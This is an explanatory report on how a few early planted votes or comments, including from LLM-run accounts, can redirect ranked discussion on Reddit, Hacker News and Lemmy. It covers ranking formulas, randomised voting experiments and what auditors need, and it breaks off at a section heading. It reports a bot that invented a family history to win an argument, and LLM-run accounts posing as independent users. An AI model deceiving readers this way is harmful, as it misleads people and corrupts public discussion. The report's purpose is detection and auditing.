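# How few AI-generated early votes and comments can redirect ranked online discussion

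## What ranked discussion is and what counts as redirecting it

A ranked discussion is an online forum that orders its posts or comments by a rule that uses readers' votes. Reddit is the best-known example. Hacker News works similarly, as did Digg until it closed in 2026. Moderators can remove items, but no editor picks what goes at the top. Readers vote items up or down, and the resulting order largely decides what later readers see.

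Anyone who controls several accounts could exploit this. An injection is a set of votes or comments that one actor plants to look like the activity of independent users. A small injection may change what many people later read if it comes early enough. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now run the accounts. Researchers have done few direct experiments with LLM-run accounts that vote, so most of the evidence comes from human votes, scripted votes and simulations, and we have to infer how it applies to LLMs.

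### From vote to position and back

On Reddit, users submit posts (a link, an image, a question) to topic communities called subreddits. Each post has a score, its upvotes minus its downvotes. Readers comment on the post and reply to each other's comments, so the discussion forms a tree. Comments have scores too, but Reddit ranks each comment only against other replies to the same parent, and by default it shows only the top 200 (Glenski and Weninger, 2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*). A well-liked reply can therefore be hidden beneath a parent that few people liked.

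Readers can choose among several sort orders. "New" sorts by time, "top" by score, and "controversial" favours items with many votes in both directions. Other orders weigh score against age. In an example from *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, two posts both have a score of 8, and the one from 30 minutes ago ranks above the one from an hour ago. Reddit has used the name "best" for two separate rules, one for comments and one for the home feed. It introduced the comment rule in October 2009. The forum LessWrong later copied that rule, expecting it to make good late comments easier to see, according to its announcement, *new best comment sorting system*. The home feed rule once combined votes, a post's age and the time a user had spent in a community. Social Media Today quotes Reddit on replacing that formula, for mobile users, with machine learning that predicts what each person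 will enjoy.

Most people keep the site's default order. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year and found that the volunteers changed the order in only 3% of page loads. The default ranking rule is therefore the one to study when estimating what planted votes can do.

A post's votes affect its position, and its position affects how many votes it gets. If some of a new post's few readers upvote it, the ranking rule moves it up the list. Its exposure (the number of people who see it) then grows, and some of those people vote too. The volunteers in the 2017 study were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth, and browsing fell sharply between the 25th and 26th posts, where Reddit's page ended. As Glenski and Weninger point out, greater exposure may instead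 bring a post more downvotes, which can move it down the list. On Reddit, extra exposure tends to help because the great majority of votes are upvotes.

In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied the loop on r/popular, a feed of trending posts from across Reddit. They recorded the feed every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 10,000 of the posts. A post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes as an otherwise similar one had 161% greater odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Higher-ranked posts also drew comments faster, and the rate dropped steeply below rank 80. These are correlations, and an interesting post will attract votes and hold its rank without either causing the other. A typical post on the feed received about 360 votes every ten minutes, so doubling that rate would need hundreds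 of accounts. To have an effect, a handful of planted votes has to come much earlier, when a post is still competing for its first readers.

### How few people vote

Half of the volunteers whom Glenski and colleagues logged voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site. They had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical, but a larger survey also suggests that few users vote on new posts. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) asked 2,162 players of an online game about their Reddit habits. About 63% said they vote on posts, but only 13% said they vote in r/new, the list where posts appear before votes have ranked them. The people who decide whether a new post gains wider attention are thus perhaps a fifth of those who vote at all.

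In the data that Glenski and Weninger collected in 2013 and 2014 for their voting experiments, at least half of posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes. Three extra upvotes would more than double a score of 2 but barely change a score of 2,000.

Quality only partly determines which posts get attention. *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (Olson, 2015) describes researcher Eric Gilbert's finding that readers of r/pics, a subreddit for images, ignored about 52% of its popular links the first time someone posted them. The same links did very well on a second or third attempt. The hour and the audience will have differed between attempts, so the finding doesn't cleanly measure luck, but it does show that good material often fails because it lacks a few early votes.

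Voters also don't look very closely at what they vote on. The 2017 volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of them they opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. In those cases they were reacting to the headline, and presumably to whatever the page showed beside it, including the score.

Comments also come from a small group, though the concentration is less extreme. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that 20% of Reddit's commenters write 84% of the comments. It also found that about half of commenters write only one comment in a month, so an account that writes two is more active than about half of them.

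### Herding, position effect and cumulative advantage

An early vote is one that an item receives while it has few others and its position is still unsettled. It can bring in further votes in different ways, and it helps to have a little notation. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, write the chance that a reader votes for an item as

chance of a vote = *r* × *v*

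where *v* is the chance that the reader sees the item at its place in the list, and *r*, the item's appeal, is the chance that a reader who has seen it votes for it. Herding is a change in *r*: people vote differently because they have seen how others voted. The position effect is a change in *v*: an item gets extra votes because it stands where more people see it. Cumulative advantage is a process over time, in which present popularity raises the chance of further popularity.

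Suppose two posts, A and B, are equally good, so one in ten readers who see either post will upvote it. Each starts with one vote, and someone plants a second vote on A. The numbers that follow are invented, except for the fourfold gap between first and tenth place.

- **Herding alone.** The forum shows both posts to 1,000 readers in random order and prints the starting scores, 2 and 1, which it never updates. The higher number makes readers a little keener on A, and 12% of them upvote it. A gains 120 votes and B gains 100.
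- **Position effect alone.** The forum hides the scores, fixes A in first place and fixes B in tenth. All 1,000 readers see A but only 250 see B. One in ten still votes for what they see, so A gains 100 and B gains 25.
- **Cumulative advantage alone.** The forum has no list and hides the scores. It shows each visitor a single post, drawn by lot, with odds in proportion to the votes so far. The next vote goes to A with probability 2/3; if A gets it, the probability for the vote after that is 3/4. On average A keeps two thirds of the votes, so when the total reaches 300 it has 200 and B has 100.

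The third forum follows a model that mathematicians call a Pólya urn. One planted vote produces an average lead of 100, which keeps growing as votes come in. Individual runs vary widely, and in the long run B still finishes ahead one time in four. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* explains that, in general, when one of two equal starters in such a model has a chance success, their expected outcomes stay in the same proportion from then on.

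On a real forum the three occur together, because a vote changes both the displayed score and the item's place in the list, and both keep updating. The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. For example, hiding scores would solve the first forum's problem but not the second's.

Hogg and Lerman tried to measure separately how position, content and visible vote counts affect votes. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick interesting items from a list of 100 science stories, with or without a count of earlier votes. The top story got about five times the attention of one in the middle. Visible counts affected the votes about half as much as position and content did. Participants showed some herding in the strict sense, recommending 50% of the stories they opened when they saw no counts and 66% when they did. They also opened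 fewer stories when counts were visible, so part of that rise may have come from choosing more carefully which stories to open.

### Three things an injection can change

Redirection is any change that an injection causes in what the forum displays, what later commenters write, or what readers believe. Each kind of change needs its own evidence: positions and exposure for the display, the text of the thread for later comments, and readers' answers or their behavior elsewhere, such as giving money, for beliefs.

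Reordering a feed sometimes shifts users' opinions and sometimes does not, and the change in what they see is not enough to tell which will happen. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. This considerably changed what they saw, with more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that switching off the algorithm in that study had no detectable political effects, but reports a different result for X. The researchers assigned X users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic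 one moved towards more conservative positions. Switching in the other direction had little effect, according to Nature Asia.

Engagement with a post can rise while support for its cause falls. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed posts for a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users. The posts appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two hostile comments, or one of each. Hostile comments raised reactions, comments and shares by roughly 43% and link clicks by 15%. In a companion survey, similar comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%. An auditor who measured only engagement would have concluded that the hostile comments helped the organisation. The comments came from real users, and the experiment involved neither planted votes nor LLMs. It does show that two comments can influence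 people who never comment themselves, so measuring that influence requires asking readers as well as reading the thread.

### What LLM-run accounts add

Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, trace bots on Reddit back to December 2005, six months after the site opened. Most of the 3,389 accounts they studied do useful or harmless work in the open, such as moderating or making jokes. Research on other platforms describes less innocent bots, including amplifiers that inflate a post's apparent popularity, impersonators, and squads of accounts for sale. There is no reliable count of bots on Reddit, and Sun and colleagues say they probably undercount covert ones, since such accounts may disappear before enough users have labelled them.

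An LLM adds almost nothing to casting a vote, because an upvote contains no text. Glenski and Weninger used an ordinary program to cast some 129,000 votes on posts and comments in 2013 and 2014. LLMs make more difference to the comments that accounts write. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review of research from 2019 to 2024, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that older bots worked from scripts and fixed rules, so their comments tended to repeat, whereas LLM-run accounts write personalised text that fits the conversation. Coordinated accounts, which act together under one actor's control, can therefore disagree about details, answer follow-up questions and avoid sounding alike.

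AI-run accounts can also have an invented personal history. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a Reddit comment in which a bot tried to win an argument by making up a Hispanic wife, her parents' emigration from El Salvador and the family's voting habits. A history of such comments makes an account look like a real person's, so its votes are harder to tell from organic votes, which real users cast independently.

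The third change is in cost. Xiong and colleagues argue that each new variation costs an attacker little, while defenders must pay to check each case and risk punishing real users. They put no price on an account, so their argument is only about which side has the cost advantage and can't be used to estimate a budget.

It is less certain that the extra plausibility increases influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to early posts and comments on Reddit, using one account that looked human and one that announced itself as a bot. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make recipients more active, and their later contributions drew no more votes or replies. Recipients did write back, more often to the account that looked human. An award with a stock message is a much simpler stimulus than a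 conversation, and Oda and colleagues warn that more sophisticated schemes that simulate human conversation might succeed. The experiment also provides no evidence on whether planted votes change the ranking of the posts or comments that receive them.

### The order of the work

An auditor estimating how many planted votes or comments would redirect a particular forum has to work in sequence, because each step needs a figure from the one before. The auditor starts with the ranking rule, which determines how far one vote moves an item of a given age and score. Randomised experiments then show how an added vote affects later votes. Next, the auditor judges whether that effect compounds, as in the urn, or fades as organic votes arrive. Planted comments need a separate estimate because they can sway readers without moving anything up the list.

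Only then can we say how many injected votes and comments are enough to redirect a discussion, and that number sets the standard for detection. If eight votes can redirect a forum, it needs a detector that can catch as few as eight. If no detector can do that without flagging many real users, the forum has to rely on a ranking rule that gives early votes less influence, or on stricter checks on who may vote and comment.

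## Reading a ranking rule: how far a few votes move a post or comment

A ranking rule turns an item's votes, and usually its age, into a score, and the forum sorts items by that score. An auditor can find the effect of four extra votes by recalculating the item's score with them included and counting how many other items it passes. This count covers only the direct effect of the votes, before readers react to the item's new position.

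Reddit once released its code as open source, so its old rules for ranking posts and comments are public. It has since changed how it orders the home feed, and it does not publish its current formulas. Hacker News also released a version of its code and still describes its rule in outline. The old formulas are still the best way to see why a few votes can matter so much at the start and so little later.

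### Reddit's "hot" rule for posts

Reddit's "hot" order gave each post the value

hot = *sign* × log₁₀(max(|*s*|, 1)) + *t* / 45,000

where *s* is the post's score and |*s*| is the score without any minus sign. The *sign* is 1 for a positive score, 0 for a score of zero and −1 for a negative one. The posting time, *t*, is in seconds since the morning of 8 December 2005. *Deriving the Reddit Formula* defines every term, and Blender, the 3D graphics project, reuses the function with a link to the file in Reddit's code that it came from.

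A post's time term never changes. Old posts sink because newer ones start with a larger *t*. Multiplying a score by ten adds 1 to the logarithm, and posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later adds 1 to the time term. A post therefore needs ten times the score to stay level with one submitted 12.5 hours after it, as mitodl's *Sorting*, a set of notes on MIT's copy of the Reddit code, also explains. It follows that adding *k* votes to a positive score *s* is worth

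12.5 × log₁₀((*s* + *k*) / *s*) hours

of freshness. The post ranks as if its author had submitted it that much later.

| Score before | Score after four upvotes | Freshness gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.7 hours |
| 10 | 14 | 1.8 hours |
| 100 | 104 | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | 78 seconds |

A new post has 1 point, from its author, so four early upvotes bring it to 5. If a subreddit receives three posts an hour and nobody votes on the others, that post stays above every newer one for 8.7 hours. About 26 posts arrive in that time, roughly one of Reddit's 25-post pages. The four votes are worth just as many hours in a busy subreddit, but other posts there have more votes too, and one of the same age with 100 points is still 16 hours ahead. Gaining one hour takes about a fifth more score, which is 1 vote at 5 points, 20 votes at 100 and about 400 at 2,000.

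The effect of an early downvote depends on whether it comes before or after the first upvote. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 all give the same value, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A downvote on a brand-new post therefore leaves it where it is, but the next upvote has no effect either, because it only brings the score back to 1. If someone has already upvoted the post, the downvote takes it from 2 points to 1, which lowers it as much as if it had been posted 3.8 hours earlier.

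One downvote did far more damage under an earlier version of the rule, in which the sign multiplied the time term instead of the logarithm. By the end of 2013 the time term had reached about 5,700, whereas the logarithm of a score of 10,000 is 4. A new post whose first vote was a downvote fell to a score of 0, lost its entire time term and dropped below every post with a positive score. In *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*, mbillard dates a change in the rule to 12 January 2014. Glenski and Weninger ran their voting experiments from September 2013 to the end of January 2014, so most of their downvotes on posts fell under the harsher version, and the results may not apply to the later one.

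### Hacker News and other time-decay rules

Hacker News divides votes by age:

value = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. The exponent on age, known as gravity, is larger than the exponent on votes, so every story eventually sinks. The code available in 2009 had the same shape, with votes raised to a power below one and age to a power above one (*Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, 2009). To check whether the live site followed the published code, Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days. Most stories' positions matched the formula.

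In Shirriff's figures, at one moment on the morning of 9 November 2013, the top story had a value of 2.8 and the tenth had 0.48. By the formula, a story half an hour old needed 5 points, or four upvotes beyond the submitter's own, to match the tenth story, and 30 points to match the first. The numbers may well be higher today.

An upvote on Hacker News also made the site recalculate the story's rank. To save computing time, the site otherwise recalculated one story every 30 seconds, picked at random from the top 50, so a story that nobody voted on could stay ranked too high for many minutes.

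Lemmy, open-source software for running forums like Reddit, combines elements of both rules. In a revision to its code, Lemmy (2023) divides the logarithm of the score plus 2 by the same power of age that Hacker News uses, and sets the value to zero after a week. The choice of rule changes what a vote is worth. Take a post with 5 points and a brand-new one with 2. The two are level when the first post is

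- 5 hours old under Reddit's "hot" rule,
- 1 hour 42 minutes old on Hacker News, or
- 25 minutes old on Lemmy.

The same three-vote lead thus lasts twelve times as long on Reddit as on Lemmy, although both use a logarithm.

A ranking formula gives the value of a vote that the forum counts in full, but many votes count for less. Shirriff calculated that about 20% of stories on Hacker News's front page, and 38% on the second page, carried some penalty. A penalty factor of 0.4 makes each vote worth about 0.3 of a vote. To stop flame wars, Hacker News severely penalized stories that had at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. One story dropped from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments. Planted comments can therefore push a story down. On Lobsters, a smaller link-sharing site, points on comments help lift the story, but Raykar (2026) notes that the rule caps their contribution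 at the story's own score.

Hacker News confirms in its FAQ that it ranks stories and comments by dividing their points by a power of the time since posting. It also lists user flags, anti-abuse software that drops some votes, weights on accounts and sites, and moderators as influences on rank. Shirriff's own article should have ranked fifth by votes, but a penalty took it off the front page within minutes. Shirriff later heard that part of the anti-abuse software, the voting-ring detector, had misfired.

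### The "best" order for comments

Reddit's "best" rule for comments has no time term. It ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of the share of readers who would upvote it, called the Wilson lower bound:

bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of votes on the comment and *p* is the fraction that are upvotes. If those votes were a random sample of all readers' opinions, the true fraction would probably lie within some range around *p*, and the bound is the bottom of that range. The constant *z* sets how cautious the estimate is. jasonreposa (2012) uses 1.96, which gives a 95% range. For a comment with only upvotes, the formula simplifies to *n* / (*n* + *z*²), or *n* / (*n* + 3.84) at 95%.

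With few votes, the range is wide and its lower end is low, so new comments rank low until they get more votes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe's explanation on Reddit's blog, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, even though its net score is less than half as high.

Reddit's released code used a less cautious *z* of 1.28, which corresponds to an 80% range. The table gives the bound at both settings.

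| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Bound at 95% | Bound at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 | 0.832 | 0.920 |
| 19 | 1 | 18 | 0.764 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.623 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.566 | 0.753 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.436 | 0.575 |

At 95% confidence, it takes at least 19 unanimous upvotes to overtake a comment that 90 of 100 voters liked. Five are enough to overtake the contested comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, so the number needed depends heavily on the competing comment. It also depends on *z*. With the constant in Reddit's code, 10 unanimous upvotes would pass the 90-of-100 comment. If a forum used that constant, an auditor who knew only that it used the Wilson bound and assumed the textbook 95% would overestimate the votes needed in this case by 90%.

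One early downvote sharply lowers a comment's score under this rule. On a comment with five upvotes, it lowers the 95% bound from 0.566 to 0.436, slightly less than three upvotes alone would give. On the 90-of-100 comment, one more downvote lowers the bound only from 0.826 to 0.815. A new comment with one downvote needs 28 upvotes to pass the 90-of-100 comment, nine more than a comment with none.

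The bound is cautious only if the first voters are a random sample of readers. Planted votes violate this condition, yet the rule gives ten accounts controlled by one person the same statistical weight as ten strangers. It delays the effect of a small injection until there are enough votes, but it cannot detect that the votes share a source.

### What the r/popular audit found

When a ranking formula is secret, outsiders can only observe its inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues did this for r/popular, which at the time showed everyone the same order. Their recordings of the top 100 contained 134,661 posts, and they sampled 10,000 of these at random. They used each post's age, votes, comments and community size to predict whether it would stay near the top, and whether it would move, by the next recording two minutes later.

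Recent votes were the best predictor of whether a post stayed in the top 50, but comments also mattered, which they did not under the old "hot" formula. A post with twice as many total comments as a similar one had 92% greater odds of staying, one with twice as many comments in the last ten minutes had 19% greater odds, and one twice as old had 39% lower odds.

Surprisingly, posts with twice the score had 48% lower odds of staying. Chan and colleagues suspect an unobserved influence. One possible reason is that a post with a higher score but the same number of recent votes got more of its votes earlier, so it may be past its peak. The models leave most of the variation unexplained, so they identify some likely factors in the rule but are far from recovering it.

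The final version of the study, which Chan and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a comparison of posts matched on age, title, rank and comment history. Posts that had received more than 11 comments in ten minutes had about 11% greater odds of moving up than matched posts with fewer, and about 12% lower odds of moving down. Posts that climbed at least one place gained comments 8% faster over the next two minutes than posts that did not. For climbs of five or more places, the figure was 10%. The preprint had reported a larger share of toxic or removed comments near the top, but in the matched comparison, posts that climbed gained more comments of every kind and that share did not change.

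These estimates come closer to showing cause and effect than plain correlations do, but the matching did not include votes. A burst of upvotes could have both lifted a post and attracted comments, which would make it look as if the comments caused the climb or the climb caused the comments. Chan and colleagues do not claim true causality.

The audit also provides little evidence about the effect of the first few votes. Its median post was nine hours old and had a score of about 13,700. At that score, four more upvotes would have raised a post under the old "hot" rule only as much as being posted six seconds later.

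### Blurred scores and personal feeds

Reddit can display a different score from the one it ranks by. Since its early years it has "fuzzed" vote counts, adding small errors so that someone who plants votes can't easily see whether they counted. Until 2014 it fuzzed the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes, while assuring users that the difference between them was right. The errors made popular posts look disliked. In an announcement quoted by the Daily Dot, Reddit said that posts near the top tended to drift towards "55 percent like it". Reddit then removed the separate totals. Glenski and Weninger report that Reddit afterwards vouched for the accuracy of its rankings but not of its displayed scores.

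In December 2016 Reddit recalculated its scores because old anti-cheating rules had been deflating many of them. It kept slight fuzzing to make it "ever so slightly hard for cheaters", according to a Reddit announcement quoted in *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016), a copy of a report by The Verge.

Fuzzing distorts outside measurement most at low scores, where an auditor most needs precision. If a post's true score is 5 and the page shows 6, an outsider who applies the "hot" rule will make an error equivalent to about an hour of the post's age. At a score of 2,000, the same one-point error amounts to ten seconds. Fuzzing also means that herding depends on the displayed score, while the position effect depends on the true score.

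Personalisation is a bigger obstacle because it removes the single order that the formulas describe. Reddit has been moving away from shared feeds. In December 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that r/popular "sucks" and mainly reflects the tastes of the most active users, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). New accounts used to see r/popular by default, and heise online's *More personalization* describes Reddit's plan to show them personalised posts instead. On 2 April 2026 Reddit removed r/all, a less filtered feed of posts from across the site, according to Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform* (2026).

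On 28 October 2026, Reddit announced that it was splitting the home feed in two. "Following" shows only posts from communities the user has joined, while "For You" adds recommendations (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*). The recommendations are based on each user's interests and activity (Slashdot, 2026, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*).

In such a feed, four upvotes may lift a post for some readers and do nothing for others, and nobody outside the company can observe the full result. The old formulas are a better guide to lists that are the same for everyone who picks a given sort order, such as a single community's page or the comments under a post. Even there, the current constants may differ, so the formulas show the kind of effect to expect but not its exact size.

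### What an auditor needs from the platform

An auditor needs the ranking rule the platform actually runs, including its constants, the dates of any changes, and everything besides votes that affects position. A written formula is not enough if undisclosed filters drop or discount some votes. The platform can fill that gap by rerunning its logged votes through the rule with, say, five extra upvotes at a chosen minute, and reporting how far the item moves. This requires no fake votes on the live site. The platform can also test how far the item would move if its filters discarded two of the five. Rules designed to resist manipulation need the same test.

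The auditor also has to know how long an item's position stays unsettled. Replaying the same five votes at five minutes, half an hour, two hours and later shows when they stop moving a typical item by more than a few places. Shirriff found that Hacker News stories tended to collect many of their votes in the first hour or two. The window will differ between quiet and busy communities, and between day and night, so a single average for a platform would hide the communities and times most at risk. The auditor also needs frequent records, because posts on r/popular held a place for only seven and a half minutes on average and often jumped a long way when they moved. An hourly record would miss most of that movement.

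Finally, a change in position means little without knowing how many people see an item in first, tenth or fiftieth place. Platforms can count this from their logs, separately for each feed and for phones and computers. Outsiders have only partial data. Quality News, an independent project, records the rank and upvotes of Hacker News stories every minute, which shows how quickly votes arrive at each position but not how many people looked and didn't vote. For comments, the platform should also report how many readers go beyond those shown by default. In a personalised feed, an item has no single position, so the auditor should compare how many readers would have seen it with and without the extra votes.

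## What one added vote did in randomised experiments

A ranking formula shows how far an extra vote moves an item before any reader reacts. To find out how readers react, researchers have added votes to randomly chosen items on live sites and compared those items with others they left alone. Choosing at random keeps researchers from mistaking a good post's popularity for an effect of its early votes.

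Four experiments of this kind measured later votes on comments at an unnamed news site, Reddit posts, Reddit comments, and questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One upvote raised final scores by 25% on the news site and by 11% for Reddit posts, but it had no clear effect on the average Reddit comment or on later votes at Stack Overflow. One downvote made no lasting difference on the news site but cut the scores of Reddit comments by more than a third. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the sites order their items differently and their readers vote at very different rates.

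When comparing these figures, it matters whether they include the researcher's planted vote, because a one-point lead that consists only of that vote is not evidence that it influenced readers.

### Herding without a change of position

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a site where users comment on news stories and vote on each other's comments. They can't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it works much like Reddit. Over five months they followed 101,281 comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they gave 4,049 of them an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, roughly the ratio in which the site's users cast the two, and left 95,290 alone. They added each vote as soon as the comment appeared.

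*Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the paper, notes that the site did not sort comments by popularity. A planted vote therefore changed a comment's score but not its place on the page, so it could cause herding but no position effect. This makes the experiment the cleanest available measurement of herding.

The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a comment without one. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 first viewers would normally upvote a comment, 66 would after a planted upvote. Later readers did not compensate with extra downvotes, so the advantage grew, and the final ratings of comments with a planted upvote averaged 25% higher. Aral gives the site's mean rating as 1.9 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, so 25% is about half a point. Comments with a planted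 upvote were also 30% more likely to reach a rating of 10 or more.

The 25% lead, half a point, must count only organic votes. Including the planted vote would have put the upvoted comments a full point ahead, a lead of more than 50%, even if readers had not reacted. On average, every two comments given a planted upvote gained one extra real vote between them. Deleting the planted votes afterwards would not remove that real vote, which is why Aral warns that fake ratings leave a legacy even on sites that find and delete them.

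A planted downvote made readers more likely to downvote the comment but even more likely to upvote it, apparently because they thought the low score was undeserved. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that these reactions cancelled out in the long run. The site also let users mark others as friends or enemies, and a commenter's friends were quicker to upvote a comment that already had either an upvote or a downvote.

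A planted vote can raise ratings by changing people's opinions or by getting more people to vote. Planted upvotes and downvotes both increased turnout, and because the site's users mostly upvote, higher turnout alone raises ratings. To separate these effects, Muchnik and colleagues followed the same users over time. They found little evidence that planted votes attracted different kinds of voters, but similar groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes when they saw a planted upvote, which suggests that some people changed their opinion.

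The researchers detected herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven topics, averaging fewer than 600 each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in some of them. Duncan Watts, a pioneer of research on social influence, also questioned in MIT News whether the bias towards positive votes is specific to this site or common to online feedback in general. The Reddit experiments are relevant to that question, although the added votes in them also change the ranking.

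### When the vote also moves the item

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reported the experiment on Reddit posts, which Glenski and Weninger published again in 2016 alongside the one on comments. Every two minutes from 1 September 2013 to 31 January 2014, a program found the newest post on Reddit and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal odds. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour, and four days later it recorded the post's final score. The sample had 93,019 posts, of which 30,998 received an upvote, 30,796 a downvote and 31,225 neither.

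The researchers subtracted each planted upvote from the final score and added back each planted downvote, so their results also count only organic votes. One upvote raised the average final score by 11.02%, and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Collins gives the average for upvoted posts as a bit over 32 points in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, so untouched posts must have averaged about 29. The upvote therefore raised the average score by about three points, and the downvote lowered it by about one and a half.

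The subtraction is correct only if Reddit counted every planted vote. Glenski and Weninger periodically checked that Reddit had not blocked their accounts or ignored their votes, and they are confident that it counted them all. If Reddit silently dropped some, the true effects would be larger than reported, because the researchers would have corrected for votes that never reached the score.

As a percentage, the gain is less than half of what Muchnik and colleagues found. In points it is about six times as large, because the average Reddit post gets far more votes than the average comment on the news site. Unlike the news-site experiment, the Reddit experiment measures herding and the position effect together and can't separate them. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain to position, which is plausible because, under the "hot" rule, a second point raised a post's ranking as much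 as being 3.8 hours newer.

The average final score did not depend significantly on when in the first hour the vote came, although Glenski and Weninger had expected immediate votes to have more effect. A finer comparison, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, shows a slight decline with delay. It measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of posts at or below any given score. Between upvoted and untouched posts, that gap was 8.7 percentage points when the vote was immediate and 7.8 points when it came an hour later. Between downvoted and untouched posts, it was 11.9 points when the vote was immediate and 9.9 points after an hour, with no steady trend in between.

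The ranking rule may explain why an hour made so little difference. The "hot" formula gives a second point the same weight whether the vote arrives in the first minute or the sixtieth. Most posts also collect so few votes that after an hour they still have only one or two. On a forum like this, the number of votes a post already has is a better guide to whether a new vote is early than the post's age. The experiment tested no delay longer than an hour, so it doesn't show how late a vote can arrive and still have this effect.

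The effect also varied between communities. Among the subreddits that supplied the most posts, upvotes significantly raised scores in AdviceAnimals, AskReddit and videos, and downvotes lowered them in AskReddit and pics. Of the top 500 subreddits by number of posts supplied, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes and 21.6% of downvotes, and a community's volume of posts did not predict whether it would show an effect. The other communities may also have been affected, because the sample averaged fewer than 190 posts per subreddit, divided among three groups, which is too few to detect an 11% change in such uneven scores.

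### An average that a few posts control

The average score of 29 points does not describe a typical Reddit post well, since half of the posts finished with 2 or fewer and a small number with thousands. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was 11.2 for the post scores and still 6.5 after the researchers removed the top 1% of posts.

One planted upvote left the median post at 2 points, so the typical upvoted post gained nothing beyond the planted vote. The average rose because higher-scoring posts did better. One planted downvote lowered the median from 2 to 1, even after the researchers added back the point it removed, so the typical downvoted post also lost a real vote. The harsh early version of the "hot" rule may explain part of that loss.

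Skew also makes averages unreliable, because one or two very high-scoring posts that fall into one group by chance can outweigh a real effect. In an informal test on LessWrong, described in *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern flipped a coin for each of 17 posts to decide whether to add a comment beginning "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", but cast no votes. Posts with the positive comment averaged 44 points and the others 21. Without one post that scored 120, the first average drops to 33 and the gap shrinks by almost half. A test that ignores the size of outliers found no significant difference with or without that post.

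The problem is smaller with 93,019 posts, but it remains. In the Reddit data, the difference between average scores became statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 1% of posts. Neither paper states whether the 11.02% refers to the full or the trimmed data. Trimming makes the average steadier but discards the posts that most people saw, which matter most in judging whether a planted vote can redirect a forum.

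For those top posts, the papers report that an upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than an untouched one to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These too are relative increases, so if 50 in 10,000 untouched posts reached 2,000, about 62 in 10,000 upvoted ones would. The papers give no margin of error for either figure, but we can work out how many posts each increase would need to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level. The 24.6% increase would need at least 143 untouched posts, or one in about 220, to have reached 2,000, which is possible. The 7.9% increase would need more than 1,200 untouched posts, or about one in 25, to have reached 1,000, which is hard to believe when half of all posts finished with 2 points or fewer. We therefore treat the 24.6% as a rough indication and the 7.9% as too uncertain to use.

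A planted downvote did not reduce a post's chance of a very high score. Collins writes that it nearly halved that chance, but the 46.6% figure behind this claim comes from the experiment on comments.

### Why Reddit comments suffer from downvotes and gain little from upvotes

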